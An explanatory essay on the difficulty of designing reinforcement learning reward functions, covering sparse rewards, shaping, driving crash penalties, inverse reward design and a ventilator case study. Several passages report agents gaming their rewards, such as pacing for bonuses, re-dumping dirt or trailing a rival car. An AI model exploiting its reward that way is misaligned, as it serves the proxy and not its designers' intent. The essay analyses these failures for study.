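# Why reward functions for reinforcement learning are hard to design

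## What is a reward function asked to do?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Researchers have used it to train programs that play Go, race simulated cars and move robot arms. A person writes a rule, called the reward function, that gives the program a number after each step, rather than showing it the right moves. A learning algorithm then adjusts the program's behaviour to increase the total. The reward function therefore determines what the program learns, which is often not what the person intended.

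### A maze of 25 squares

A small maze can illustrate the basic terms. It is five squares by five, with walls that form a single winding corridor. The corridor runs right along the bottom row, up one square, left along the second row, up again, and so on to an exit in the top right corner, 24 moves from the start. The learning program is the agent. Its state is the square it is on, and its actions are moving up, down, left or right. A move into a wall leaves it where it was. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The reward function assigns 1 to the move that reaches the exit and 0 to every other move.

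What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards over a whole run. Later rewards usually count for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, so that if r₁ is the reward after the first move, r₂ the reward after the second and so on, the return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

With γ = 0.95, an agent that walks straight to the exit gets a return of 0.95²³, or about 0.31. An agent that wastes six moves gets about 0.23. Both receive the same reward of 1 at the exit, so in this maze only the discounting favours the quicker route. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return, where "expected" means averaged over chance, because the return in most tasks depends partly on chance.

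Many algorithms also estimate values or Q-values along the way. The value function gives, for each state, the return the agent can expect from there if it follows a certain policy. Under the optimal policy, the last square before the exit has a value of 1, the square before it 0.95, and the starting square 0.31. A Q-value is the return the agent can expect if it takes a particular action now and follows the policy afterwards. At the start, moving right has a Q-value of 0.307. Bumping into the wall has a Q-value of 0.292, because it delays the agent by only one step. The algorithm has to detect that difference of 0.015 to learn the first move.

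### Why success alone is hard to learn from

The maze's reward is sparse, meaning that the agent rarely receives any, in this case only when it succeeds. A dense reward gives the agent something at most steps. Sparse rewards have the major advantage of being faithful to the task metric, the measure of success the designer cares about. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) points out that a reward function that matches this metric exactly is often sparse.

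An untrained agent moves at random because it has no reason to prefer one move to another. Its chance of walking straight to the exit is one in 4²⁴, or about one in 280 trillion. It can also get there by a longer route, but an agent moving at random takes 2L(L + 1) steps on average to reach the end of a corridor L moves long, which is 1,200 steps in this maze. If the designer ends each run after 100 moves, roughly one run in a thousand reaches the exit, and the rest return zero whatever the agent did. The average depends heavily on the layout, and would fall to about 107 moves without the inner walls or rise to about 4,700 if the corridor were twice as long.

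Most tasks of interest have far more than 25 states. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) give a simple example in *Hindsight Experience Replay*. The state is a row of n bits, each action flips one bit, and the agent receives −1 at every step until the row matches a random target. Forty bits make about a trillion states. Beyond that size, they argue, a standard algorithm will never see any reward except −1, and methods that push the agent to explore do not help because there are too many states. In their experiment, a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q-values, solved the task with at most 13 bits.

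Learning is still difficult after the agent first finds the reward. Suppose it reaches the exit after 1,200 random moves, when 24 would have been enough. The single reward of 1 at the end doesn't show which moves led to it. Working this out is the problem of credit assignment. The simplest form of Q-learning updates each Q-value from the values of the next state, so after the first success it credits only the last move. Each later run that goes straight to the exit extends the credit one square further back.

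Two game-playing programs suggest how much this second difficulty can matter by itself. Mathewson (2024) recalls in *The Reward Problem* that the researchers who mastered Go gave their program +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other step, and that this was enough with the help of search. OpenAI tried a similar reward on Dota 2, a team video game. Training ran about ten times slower than with the team's hand-weighted mix of in-game signals, and it stalled for a while partway through. Both programs learned largely by playing copies of themselves, so one side won every match and the reward was never hard to find. But a Dota match involves thousands of decisions and a game of Go a few hundred moves at most, which probably explains some of the difference.

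Sparse rewards remain a handicap in some current work. *R^2E* (2026), which presents a system for designing rewards automatically, describes a success-only signal as making learning significantly harder, and *RDA* (2026), which presents another such system, treats it as a lower bound that any designed reward should beat. But *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) cites many recent robotics projects that use only sparse outcome rewards. These reports are compatible because how sparse a reward is in practice depends on the agent as well as on the reward rule. A robot that already succeeds one time in five receives the reward often enough to improve, while one that starts from random movements may never receive it.

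### One number, two jobs

The usual remedy is to pay the agent for signs of progress. This is reward shaping, and Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, describe it as a sum:

R′ = R + F

Here R is the true reward, F is the extra or shaping reward, and R′ is the reward the agent receives. In practice F tends to be simple. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) gives the example of a 0.2 bonus for picking up a key, and adds that such bonuses require knowledge of the task and manual tuning. The hand-written rewards for ManiSkill, a set of simulated robot tasks that *RDA* uses, typically combine a distance term with a success bonus.

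R only has to state the task. R′ has to state the task and also guide a learner that cannot yet do it, using the same number for both. In the maze, let F be 0.1 for every move that reduces the agent's straight-line distance to the exit. Even a random agent then earns some reward within its first few moves. The guidance is poor in places because the corridor doubles back, and 8 of the 24 moves lead away from the exit. At the first of these turns, the agent can earn the 0.1 only by going back the way it came. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) warns that distance rewards can have this effect in general by creating artificial local optima, where the agent settles because each small change makes things worse.

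Poor guidance slows learning, but a shaping reward can also change which policy is best. In runs with no time limit, the agent on the last square before the exit could leave, collecting 1 plus the bonus and ending the run. It could also step back and forward forever, collecting the bonus on every second move.

| Bonus | Discount factor γ | Return from leaving | Return from pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
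| 0.1 | 0.95 | 1.10 | 0.97 |
| 0.2 | 0.95 | 1.20 | 1.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 1.10 | 4.97 |

The optimal policy still leaves the maze in the first row, but never does in the other two. A designer could cause the failure in the second row by making the hint a little stronger, and the one in the third by raising γ without changing the reward function.

Booth and colleagues use a task in which the same conflict arises over something the agent actually needs. In Hungry Thirsty, a small grid has food in one corner and water in another, and the task metric is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent is not hungry. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and thirst returns with a one in ten chance at each step. It therefore makes sense to encourage drinking, and many algorithms learn faster when the reward function does so. The best reward that Singh, Lewis and Barto found in 2009,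 for a version of the task without a fixed end, gave −0.05 to an agent both hungry and thirsty and −0.01 to an agent that was only hungry, a difference of 0.04 that encouraged drinking. If the designer raises the reward for "hungry but not thirsty" to the level of the rewards for being fed, the optimal policy is to stand at the water and drink.

This damage is easy to miss because, as Knox and colleagues observe, shaping can speed up learning while lowering, roughly speaking, the best performance the agent can reach. A designer who watches only the early part of the learning curve will see an improvement. Some choices of F avoid the problem. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out the theory of one such family, potential-based shaping, which leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

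### The textbook advice

Sutton and Barto, who wrote the standard introduction to reinforcement learning, advise designers to leave hints out of the reward. Booth and colleagues quote them as writing that the reward should convey "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved." For example, a chess program should be rewarded only for winning. If it is also rewarded for each captured piece, it may learn to capture pieces even when doing so loses the game.

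Russell and Norvig give nearly the same rule in their AI textbook. In the chapter *Intelligent Agents*, they describe a vacuum cleaner whose performance is measured by the amount of dirt it cleans up in an eight-hour shift. The machine can maximise that score by cleaning up the dirt, dumping it on the floor and cleaning it up again. They suggest awarding a point for each clean square at each time step, which measures the state of the floor and leaves the method to the machine. Knox and colleagues note that Sutton and Barto would put the designer's knowledge of good methods in the agent's initial policy or initial value function rather than in the reward function.

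Few designers follow the rule. Booth and colleagues say that people rarely use sparse reward functions in practice, and they point out that Sutton and Barto break the rule themselves. Dyna-Q+, an agent in the textbook, receives r + κ√τ instead of the plain reward r, where τ is the number of steps since the agent last tried the action and κ sets the size of the bonus. The bonus rewards a way of behaving, but the breach is mild because it favours neglected actions in general and gives no hint about the route to the goal.

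Designers often ignore this advice because it covers only one of the reward function's two jobs. It helps keep the statement of the task accurate, but it helps little when the agent never succeeds by chance. Driving is a typical example. Knox and colleagues explain that much of a drive's value depends on whether the car arrives, and that after minutes or hours on the road it is hard to trace this outcome back to particular steering decisions, which makes shaping very tempting.

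Sometimes the first hint creates the need for another. Mathewson describes how Sony AI trained an agent to race in the video game Gran Turismo. The team rewarded progress around the track, which gave the agent useful feedback early on. But when an opponent was fast enough, the agent learned to follow it and collect progress reward without risking a collision. So the designers added a reward for passing. Overtaking is a means of winning, so the textbook rule excludes it from the reward. The designers included it because of what they had seen the agent do, which is how most reward design proceeds in practice.

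### What the designer has to know

Andrychowicz and colleagues had to deal with both jobs in experiments with a simulated robot arm, which had to push a box to a target, slide a puck to a place beyond its reach, or lift a box to a point in the air. With a sparse reward, a standard algorithm failed at all three tasks, but their own technique learned them almost perfectly. It replays each failed run as though the goal had been wherever the object ended up, so the run counts as a success. When they instead tried several rewards based on the distance between the object and the target, neither the standard algorithm nor their improved one solved any of the tasks.

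The designers understood the task, since a box nearer its target is better placed than one further away. They offer two explanations for the failure. First, the shaped reward differed greatly from the condition for success, which was only whether the object ended within a certain radius of the goal. Second, it penalized clumsy early pushes, and in some runs an agent that could not yet move the box precisely learned not to touch it at all. The second problem depends on the learner, so the designers could not have found it by thinking about the task alone. The result is limited to fairly simple reward formulas. Other researchers had trained an arm to stack one brick on another with a five-term reward, but they had to weight the terms carefully.

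Andrychowicz and colleagues conclude from this that writing a reward takes "both RL expertise and domain-specific knowledge". The designer must know what counts as success in the task and foresee how the algorithm will respond to the reward values. This claim can be tested. If it is right, knowing either the task or the algorithm well will not make up for misjudging the other. If people with both kinds of knowledge still write bad rewards, having both is not enough.

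## What must a designer know about the task?

Almost any adult can tell a good car journey from a bad one, but it is hard to turn that judgment into a numerical reward. A designer has to decide which outcomes matter, how to measure each of them, how much of one to give up for another, and whose interests to count. The reward also has to make sense on roads the designer never thought about.

### Which outcomes matter, and to whom

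Knox and colleagues list eight attributes that a driving reward might have to measure: progress towards the destination, time on the road, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on the world outside the car, such as pollution. Official statistics can't replace this list. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report miles per disengagement, which covers only distance and one kind of bad event, the automatic mode switching off or the safety driver taking control. A cautious safety driver can also worsen this figure by taking over early, even when that prevents a collision.

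A designer's first list of objectives tends to mix ends with means. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, suggest asking why each item matters, and then why that answer matters. "Avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" are both ways to save time. "Avoid tolls" and "take fuel-efficient routes" save money, while "drive safely" and "drive smoothly" reduce collisions and discomfort. A non-expert could use this procedure to follow the textbook advice to reward ends rather than means.

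The answers depend on whom the designer asks. A passenger late for a flight and a parent who lives on the route want different speeds. Knox and colleagues also list manufacturers, taxi companies, regulators, cyclists and pedestrians as stakeholders, and they expect the right balance to vary by region and even by occasion. Ideally, they say, a designer would write many reward functions, or one that takes the context as an input.

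### Measuring an outcome

The share of the route that a car covers in each step is the obvious measure of progress, but it can score two taxi services equally when one is clearly better. The shares add up to 1 over a complete trip, so a service that always drops its passengers exactly halfway averages 0.5, and so does one that completes half of its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Knox and colleagues would certainly prefer the service that cancels. A better measure would depend on what the passenger can do at the drop-off point. Someone going to a pharmacy for urgent medicine loses far more by stopping short than someone going there for a snack, and the car is unlikely to have information about the purpose of the trip.

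Obedience to the law is harder to quantify. Penalties can be fines, hours lost to police and courts, or time in prison, with no obvious way to convert between them, and they don't account for the harm to everyone else. Passenger comfort is also difficult to measure. A late but safe stop can frighten a passenger who can't tell whether the car has detected the obstacle. A survey might reveal this, but people's reports of their own experience are biased, so Knox and colleagues wonder whether tracking if passengers use the service again would be better.

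When designers cannot measure an outcome directly, they usually measure a stand-in, which can fail in ways that only someone who knows the task would foresee. Shi and Knox suggest measuring either peak acceleration or the rate at which acceleration changes when the goal is to minimise collisions. This works for a crash into a wall. But a car that hits a pedestrian may slow down less sharply than one that brakes hard to avoid the same pedestrian, and the measure would then favour the collision. Shi and Knox recognise that agents can exploit such measures, and recommend using several different ones so that an agent can score well on all of them only by doing roughly what the designer wanted.

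### How much crash risk a reward accepts

Designers usually combine the attributes in a weighted sum. Most people can't say directly whether a weight of −50 for a crash is right, but they can say how much risk of a crash they would accept. The indifference test therefore finds the crash risk at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return, and compares it with the risk people would accept.

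Suppose a safe trip returns 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. If the probability of a crash is q, the expected return from driving is

10(1 − q) − 50q = 10 − 60q

The expected return from driving is zero when the crash probability q is 1/6, so the agent prefers driving to parking at any lower risk. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) use the same returns and calculate that a car that crashes on one trip in ten has an expected return of 4, compared with 0 for staying parked. Knox marks this as a mismatch with what people want in lecture slides titled *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*. The reward ranks the three outcomes correctly, with the safe trip first and the crash last, but the differences between their returns are wrong. A designer who checks only the order will not notice this error.

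People's real tolerance for risk implies surprisingly large penalties for crashing. A crash would have to return −9,990 to keep the car parked whenever the risk of crashing exceeds one in a thousand, and −999,990 if the threshold were one in 100,000.

Knox and colleagues applied the test to published work on reinforcement learning for driving. They examined ten papers in detail, nine of which allowed the calculation. They first asked the simpler question of whether a car that drives well and then crashes halfway gets a higher return than a car that never moves. It does under seven of the nine reward functions, so an agent that maximises return would choose to drive to a certain crash over staying parked. One of the seven functions came with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. This function gives 1 point for each metre of progress and, as Knox and colleagues describe it, subtracts 0.00002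 for total collision damage, which the car regains by moving a fiftieth of a millimetre. On a one-kilometre route, the return is 501 for the crash, 0 for the parked car and 1,003 for the safe trip.

The other two reward functions rank the crash last but still favor driving at a high risk of crashing. Isele and colleagues (2018) trained a car to cross intersections with a reward of +1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each fifth of a second. Knox and colleagues estimate that a safe crossing returns 0.8, a crash halfway −10.1, and waiting until the 20-second limit −1. Crossing therefore has a higher expected return than waiting unless the risk of a crash exceeds about one in six. Much of this tolerance comes from the time penalty. If waiting returned 0, the threshold would be about one in 14. For the second reward function, from the crowd-driving system LeTS-Drive (2019),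 the threshold is about one in 26.

To compare these figures with human drivers, Knox and colleagues converted them into distance per collision. The intersection reward favours driving as long as the car covers at least 0.11 km per collision, and for the LeTS-Drive reward the threshold is 1.02 km. Even the strictest of the nine reward functions would favour driving if the car crashed 2,000 times as often as they estimate a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States does.

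The estimates are rough because Knox and colleagues had to assume route lengths and speeds for several papers, left out discounting, and used figures for human drivers that cover only collisions reported to the police. One of the seven failing rewards was also for a racing game, where real-world safety standards do not apply. But these errors would have to be enormous to close a 2,000-fold gap.

A better defence of low crash penalties is that a beginner crashes often, so under a realistic penalty it may correctly learn not to drive at all, and then never improve. Knox and colleagues reply that a designer can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves. Either way, the designer has to know the true value, and can't learn it by choosing a number only because it gets the agent moving.

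One way to find the true value is to express every outcome in money. Knox and colleagues point out that government agencies already put a price on small changes in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation used $11.6 million per statistical life in 2020. At that value, if nothing else is at stake, a trip worth $20 to the passenger is worth taking only when the risk of a death is below about one in 580,000. Discomfort and noise are harder to price. A designer can also fit the weights to people's choices between pairs of trips, but this has its own difficulties.

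### Outcomes left out and outcomes counted twice

If the reward function has no term for an outcome, the agent is indifferent to it. Knox and colleagues give the example of a car that is rewarded for progress but not for passengers' comfort. The car may well accelerate harshly because doing so saves time and incurs no penalty.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that leaving something a person values out of a reward function can be as bad as rewarding its removal. In their model, a person cares about several attributes that all draw on the same limited resources, and gives a robot a reward that covers only some of them. If the robot's optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the robot could still increase its reward by giving up some of that attribute for more of one that the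 reward covers.

A driving example shows how the damage can stay hidden at first. Speed and comfort are each scored from 0 to 10, and the squares of the two scores cannot add up to more than 100. The passenger wants the highest sum of the two scores, but the reward covers only speed.

| Stage of training | Speed (rewarded) | Comfort (omitted) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.8 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
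| Midway | 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| End | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The passenger is better off for the first half of training because the car had been too slow. After that, the loss of comfort outweighs the gains in speed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall in their example of a system that recommends content to users. They also show that the loss has no limit if the attribute omitted from the reward can fall far enough and, roughly speaking, gains elsewhere cannot make up for it.

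Real tasks meet these conditions only in part. Training usually stops well short of the optimum, and some omitted outcomes improve along with the rewarded ones. For example, driving gently to save fuel also makes the ride more comfortable. The theorem applies to omitted outcomes that compete with the rewarded ones, and a designer must know the task to tell which those are. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the person can, at least in theory, avoid the loss by revising the reward as the situation changes.

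Designers can also mistakenly count an outcome twice. Knox and colleagues describe a reward with one penalty for collisions and another for repair costs. Both include the damage that a crash does to the car, so the agent is penalized twice for it. The designer can't simply drop one of them, because the collision penalty also covers injuries and the repair penalty also covers ordinary wear. The designer would have to split the collision penalty into its parts and remove the part for repairs.

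Double counting changes the acceptable risk in the indifference test. Suppose a safe trip earns 10 and a crash earns −50, with 10 of the 50 points standing for repairs. Adding a separate repair term brings the crash to −60 and lowers the acceptable risk from one in six to one in seven, which makes the car more careful. But a designer could as easily reward both metres of progress and speed, which measure the same thing, since speed added up over time is distance. If this doubles the return from a safe trip to 20 while a crash still earns −50, the acceptable risk rises to two in seven.

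Shi and Knox propose using a diagram of causes to remove redundant terms from the reward function. The designer draws an arrow from each outcome to the outcomes it affects, and an algorithm finds the cheapest set of measurements that covers every outcome. An outcome is covered if the designer measures it or if everything that directly causes it is covered. The method depends on the designer knowing the causes. It can also replace an outcome with an earlier one, which brings the reward function closer to rewarding means rather than ends.

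### Roads the designer did not picture

Even a designer who measures and weighs everything correctly for the situations they anticipate will not anticipate every situation. In an example from *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), an engineer named Alice builds a robot to navigate to a target. She expects it to meet grass and dirt paths, so she writes a reward for reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass where possible. The robot then encounters lava. Her reward has no sensible value for lava, so the robot may drive straight into it.

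Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that the robot should treat the written reward as evidence of what Alice wants, and interpret it in light of where she expected to use it. Her reward worked on maps of grass and dirt. Adding a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour on those maps, so the robot cannot infer from the missing penalty whether she wants it to avoid lava.

The inference works as follows. Let w̃ be the reward Alice wrote, called the proxy, and w\* the one she really has in mind. Each is a list of weights, one for each feature of a route, such as the number of grass squares on it. The robot assumes that Alice is more likely to write a proxy the better it works in the training environment by her own standards:

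P(w̃ | w\*) ∝ exp(β × the true return, under w\*, that w̃ leads to in training)

The number β expresses how good a designer the robot takes Alice to be. Bayes' rule then reverses the direction of the inference:

P(w\* | w̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w\*) × P(w\*)

If Alice had liked grass, a proxy that steers the robot away from it would have served her badly, so the robot can treat that possibility as unlikely. But the robot learns nothing about lava from the proxy, because no route on the training map crosses any, and so every possible lava weight fits her choice equally well. Making this inference exactly takes a lot of computation, because it requires working out the behaviour that every alternative proxy would have produced. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore approximate it, either with a sample of alternatives or by treating the proxy's behaviour in training as if a person had demonstrated it.

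The robot still needs a rule for acting on its uncertainty. Suppose each move subtracts 1 point, a 6-move route crosses one lava square, and the way around takes 10 moves. Suppose also that three values for lava are equally likely.

| Value of a lava square | Return through the lava | Return going around |
|---|---|---|
| +5 | −1 | −10 |
| 0 | −6 | −10 |
| −10 | −16 | −10 |
| Average of the three | −7.7 | −10 |
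| Worst of the three | −16 | −10 |

A robot that maximises the average reward goes through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have it choose the route with the best worst case, which here goes around the lava.

The experiments testing this used simulated grid maps and measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In one version, lava was simply new. In another, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but on the test maps lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. In both versions, the robot that inferred Alice's intentions entered the lava less often than one that took her reward literally. The same was true in a harder version, where the robot had no lava detector and saw each square only as 50 raw measurements. Both robots did worse when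 the reward depended on a classifier that knew only the three familiar terrains. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. The other robot had a harder inference to make, because the classified terrain was no longer a simple weighted sum of the raw measurements.

The experiments involved no human designers, and in the simpler versions the experimenters drew the proxy at random. The results therefore show that the inference works if its assumption about designers is true, but not whether real designers behave that way. The caution also has drawbacks. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold, and a car that stops whenever something looks new could be dangerous. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think it will be better to use the uncertainty to ask the designer further questions.

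Two methods get more knowledge out of the designer by changing which situations the designer has to think about. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each training environment, and the system combines these rewards as independent pieces of evidence of the intended reward. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), the system proposes new environments to the designer, choosing those that should most improve performance after deployment.

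### When the knowledge belongs to two people

Muslimani and colleagues point out that in real applications the knowledge needed to design a reward function is usually divided between a domain expert, who knows what good results look like, and an engineer, who knows how to write the function. The expert states preferences, constraints and desired outcomes, and the engineer has to find numbers that satisfy them.

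Taylor (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches*, lists how to get this knowledge from experts as an open question in the field. How people can help depends on their skills. A pilot can demonstrate how to fly a plane, while someone with no training can still say which of two flights looked better. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, break the conversation into steps. A facilitator draws out the stakeholder's objectives, the two work out which of these can be measured with the available data, and they turn those into code before anyone sets a weight. Language models played both parts in their experiments, so the results do not show how well the procedure would draw knowledge out of a human expert.

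Muslimani and colleagues offer the engineer a way to check the result. An expert ranks some possible outcomes, and a score from −1 to 1 measures how well that ranking agrees with the one the reward function implies. In the driving example, an expert would probably rank the safe trip first, then staying parked, then the car that crashes one time in ten, then the certain crash. The reward of 10, 0 and −50 swaps the middle two. Five of the six pairs are in the right order and one is not, which gives a score of (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. In a small study with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, access to the score raised by 41% the rate at which they picked reward functions that led to good policies. The score treats all disagreements as equally serious, so it doesn't reflect that the one disagreement here is over whether to use a car that crashes on a tenth of its trips.

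### A reward for mechanical ventilation

Intensive care provides an example of experts and engineers sharing the work. A mechanical ventilator breathes for patients who cannot breathe well enough on their own, but the wrong settings can injure their lungs. *IntelliLung* (Yousuf, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a European project in which 15 medical and technical partners are developing a program to recommend settings. The program learns from hospital records covering more than 1.2 million hours of ventilation from 12,572 patients.

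Most earlier systems of this kind rewarded survival. The review *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare* notes that many people equate reward in medicine with survival, which leaves out cost, quality of life and how well patients tolerate the treatment. In ventilation, survival also depends heavily on the underlying disease, so it is a poor measure of how well the ventilator was set. Yousuf and colleagues worked with clinicians to choose two other objectives, which were to shorten the time on the ventilator and to keep the patient's vital signs within safe limits.

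Their reward has three parts, which the agent receives for every hour of ventilation. The first, between 0 and 1, is the weighted share of seven measurements, such as blood pH and heart rate, that fall within ranges the physicians helped to set. The second is a constant −1. Without it, the agent could collect more reward by keeping a stable patient on the ventilator longer. The third grows with the number of days in the first month that the patient spends alive and off the ventilator.

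To see whether these choices mattered, Yousuf and colleagues compared the Q-values that the algorithm learned under different rewards. When the reward combined 100 points for survival, −100 for death and the safe-range term, the correlation between Q-values and time in the safe ranges was only 0.04. With the new reward, it was 0.37. The earlier reward included the right attribute, but the safe-range term was worth at most 1 point an hour and made almost no difference beside a term worth 100. The comparison shows that the learned Q-values reflected the objectives the clinicians chose. The project has not yet run trials to test whether patients would do better.

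The published details also show how easily a reward can count the same thing twice. Three of the seven measurements describe oxygen in the blood, and two of those are the same quantity measured in different ways. Each of the three has a weight of 2 out of a total of 12, so oxygen makes up half of the safe-range term, while blood pH makes up a sixth. The physicians may have intended this, but a reader can't tell from the individual weights. A plainer case of double counting appears in *Reinforcement Learning to Prevent Acute Care Events Among Medicaid Populations*, where the reward subtracts points for an emergency visit or hospital stay and also adds a bonus for avoiding one.

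The ventilator reward has a second problem, which a physician could hardly be expected to find. For a patient whose measurements are all in range, the −1 cancels the first term and leaves only the bonus for days off the ventilator. The agent receives this bonus every hour, so a patient who comes off after n days earns the agent a total proportional to n(30 − n), which peaks at 15 days. With the discount factor of 0.99 an hour that the project used for one of its algorithms, the peak comes after about a week. By this formula, the agent earns more from a stable patient who stays on the ventilator for a week than from one who comes off after a day, even though the bonus shrinks to zero as ventilation approaches the limit. Yousuf and colleagues argue that this shrinking makes the bonus safe, and in their data longer episodes did have lower Q-values on average.

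A reward that suits one group of patients may also fail on another. *medR* (2026), which presents a method for designing clinical rewards automatically, considered a reward based on ventilator-free days for comparison. That reward was too sparse for efficient training on the study's own group of patients, so the study used a different one. It concluded that a fixed reward may not carry over between groups, even within the same dataset.

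## What must a designer know about the learning algorithm?

In the ventilation example, discounting alone cut the highest-reward stay from 15 days to about a week. Engineers usually choose the discount factor and similar settings to make learning work, but these settings also affect which behaviour a reward function encourages and whether the agent learns it.

### How far ahead the agent looks

Suppose an agent can collect a reward of 1 now or walk to a reward of 10 that is 20 steps away. With a discount factor of γ, the distant reward is worth 10γ²⁰ at the start. If γ = 0.9, that is 1.22, so the optimal policy is to walk. If γ = 0.8, it is 0.12, so the optimal policy is to take the 1. The optimal policy changes at about γ = 0.89, so a designer needs to know the discount factor as well as the reward function to tell which policy is optimal.

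Knox suggests converting the discount factor into time. A self-driving car often makes a decision every tenth of a second. At γ = 0.9 a reward loses 90% of its value in 2.2 seconds, at 0.99 in 23 seconds, and at 0.999 in just under four minutes. So at γ = 0.9, a crash five seconds away counts for half a percent of its penalty, however carefully the designer chose that penalty.

Raising γ solves this problem but makes learning harder. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, trained four standard algorithms on 15 simulated robot tasks with no fixed end, using γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.999. In five of the tasks, the simulator put running or walking robots back on their feet after a fall. On these, the widely used algorithm PPO lost between 17% and 42% of its advantage over random behaviour with the higher γ. Most other combinations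 of task and algorithm also got worse, but on a swimming task two of the algorithms did about eight times as well.

Knox therefore distinguishes the problem's discount factor, which expresses how much less a later reward matters, from the algorithm's, which engineers lower to keep learning stable. In the deep learning papers Knox has seen, the algorithm's discount factor is never above 0.999 and usually no higher than 0.99. For tasks with a natural end, Knox would not discount in the problem at all, because people don't discount when they judge outcomes.

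### The size of the numbers

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number, so the optimal policies stay the same. The simplest form of Q-learning, starting from Q-values of zero, also makes the same choices, because all its estimates scale by that number too. Most modern algorithms are more sensitive to the scale of rewards.

Some algorithms adjust the policy directly. A simple one keeps a score for each action and, after the agent acts, raises the chosen action's score in proportion to the reward. Suppose two actions are equally likely at first and the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, is 0.1. If the first action the agent tries earns a reward of 1, the probability of choosing it again rises from 50% to 52.5%. If it earns 100, the probability rises to 99.995%, and the agent will try the other action about once in 22,000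 choices, even if that action is better. With a reward of 0.01, the probability barely changes. The designer therefore can't choose a sensible size for the rewards without knowing the learning rate.

In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) multiplied the rewards in simple games by factors from 0.001 to 1,000. Scores ran from 0 for random play to 1 for ideal play. With rewards 1,000 times larger, A2C, a standard algorithm that adjusts the policy directly, scored 0.002. It scored 0.996 when Luo added PopArt, which continually rescales the algorithm's prediction targets to a standard size. Neither version learned much when the rewards were very small.

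Luo mainly studied Disco103, a learning rule that an automated search discovered. In Catch, a game in which a paddle must catch a falling ball, Disco103 scored at least 0.8 across the full range of reward sizes. When Luo kept resetting the rule's internal memory to zero, it reached that score only when the rewards were multiplied by 1 to 1,000. Disco103 seems to adapt to the size of the rewards as it learns. An algorithm like this would save the designer from having to decide how large to make the rewards, though the memory mattered more in some games than in others.

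Rescaling the reward helps some learning algorithms more than others. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), an agent adjusted the settings of an evolutionary search program while it ran. The reward was the progress made minus the computation used, and its values varied more widely on larger problems. DDQN, an improved deep Q-network, failed on the larger problems until the researchers divided the reward by the problem size. Even then, its best policies came from early in training. The same change hardly helped PPO, which did badly with either version.

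Clipping is a cruder way to control reward size. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the standard deep Q-network clips every reward to the range from −1 to 1 to stabilise training. A large gain then counts the same as a small one, so the agent learns to collect as many gains as possible, regardless of size.

Knox gives the example of a car that earns 1 for reaching its destination and −1,000,000 for a collision. If staying parked returns 0, the indifference test gives an acceptable crash risk of about one in a million. Clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 changes the collision penalty to −1 and raises the acceptable risk to one in two. The designer's code still contains the original penalty, so reviewing the reward function would not reveal the problem.

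### Adding a constant to every reward

In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to every return. The ranking of policies stays the same, but the agent may explore differently, because most algorithms start with value estimates close to zero. With γ = 0.99, adding 0.1 to every reward raises all the true values by 10. An action the agent has never tried still has an estimate near zero, so it looks worse than the actions the agent has tried, and the agent keeps choosing those. Subtracting 0.1 makes the tried actions look worse than the untried ones, which pushes the agent to explore.

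*Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) uses both effects. It recommends a positive constant when an agent learns from a fixed set of records and should stay close to what they cover, and a negative one when the agent needs to explore.

An early experiment with the Hungry Thirsty grid seems to show the same effect. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) compared reward functions that depended only on whether the agent was hungry. Agents did very poorly when hungry steps gave 0 and other steps gave a positive reward. They did better when the two rewards could be any numbers, although the only sensible goal was still to avoid hunger. Singh and colleagues presume that the improvement came from negative rewards, which made starting values near zero optimistic.

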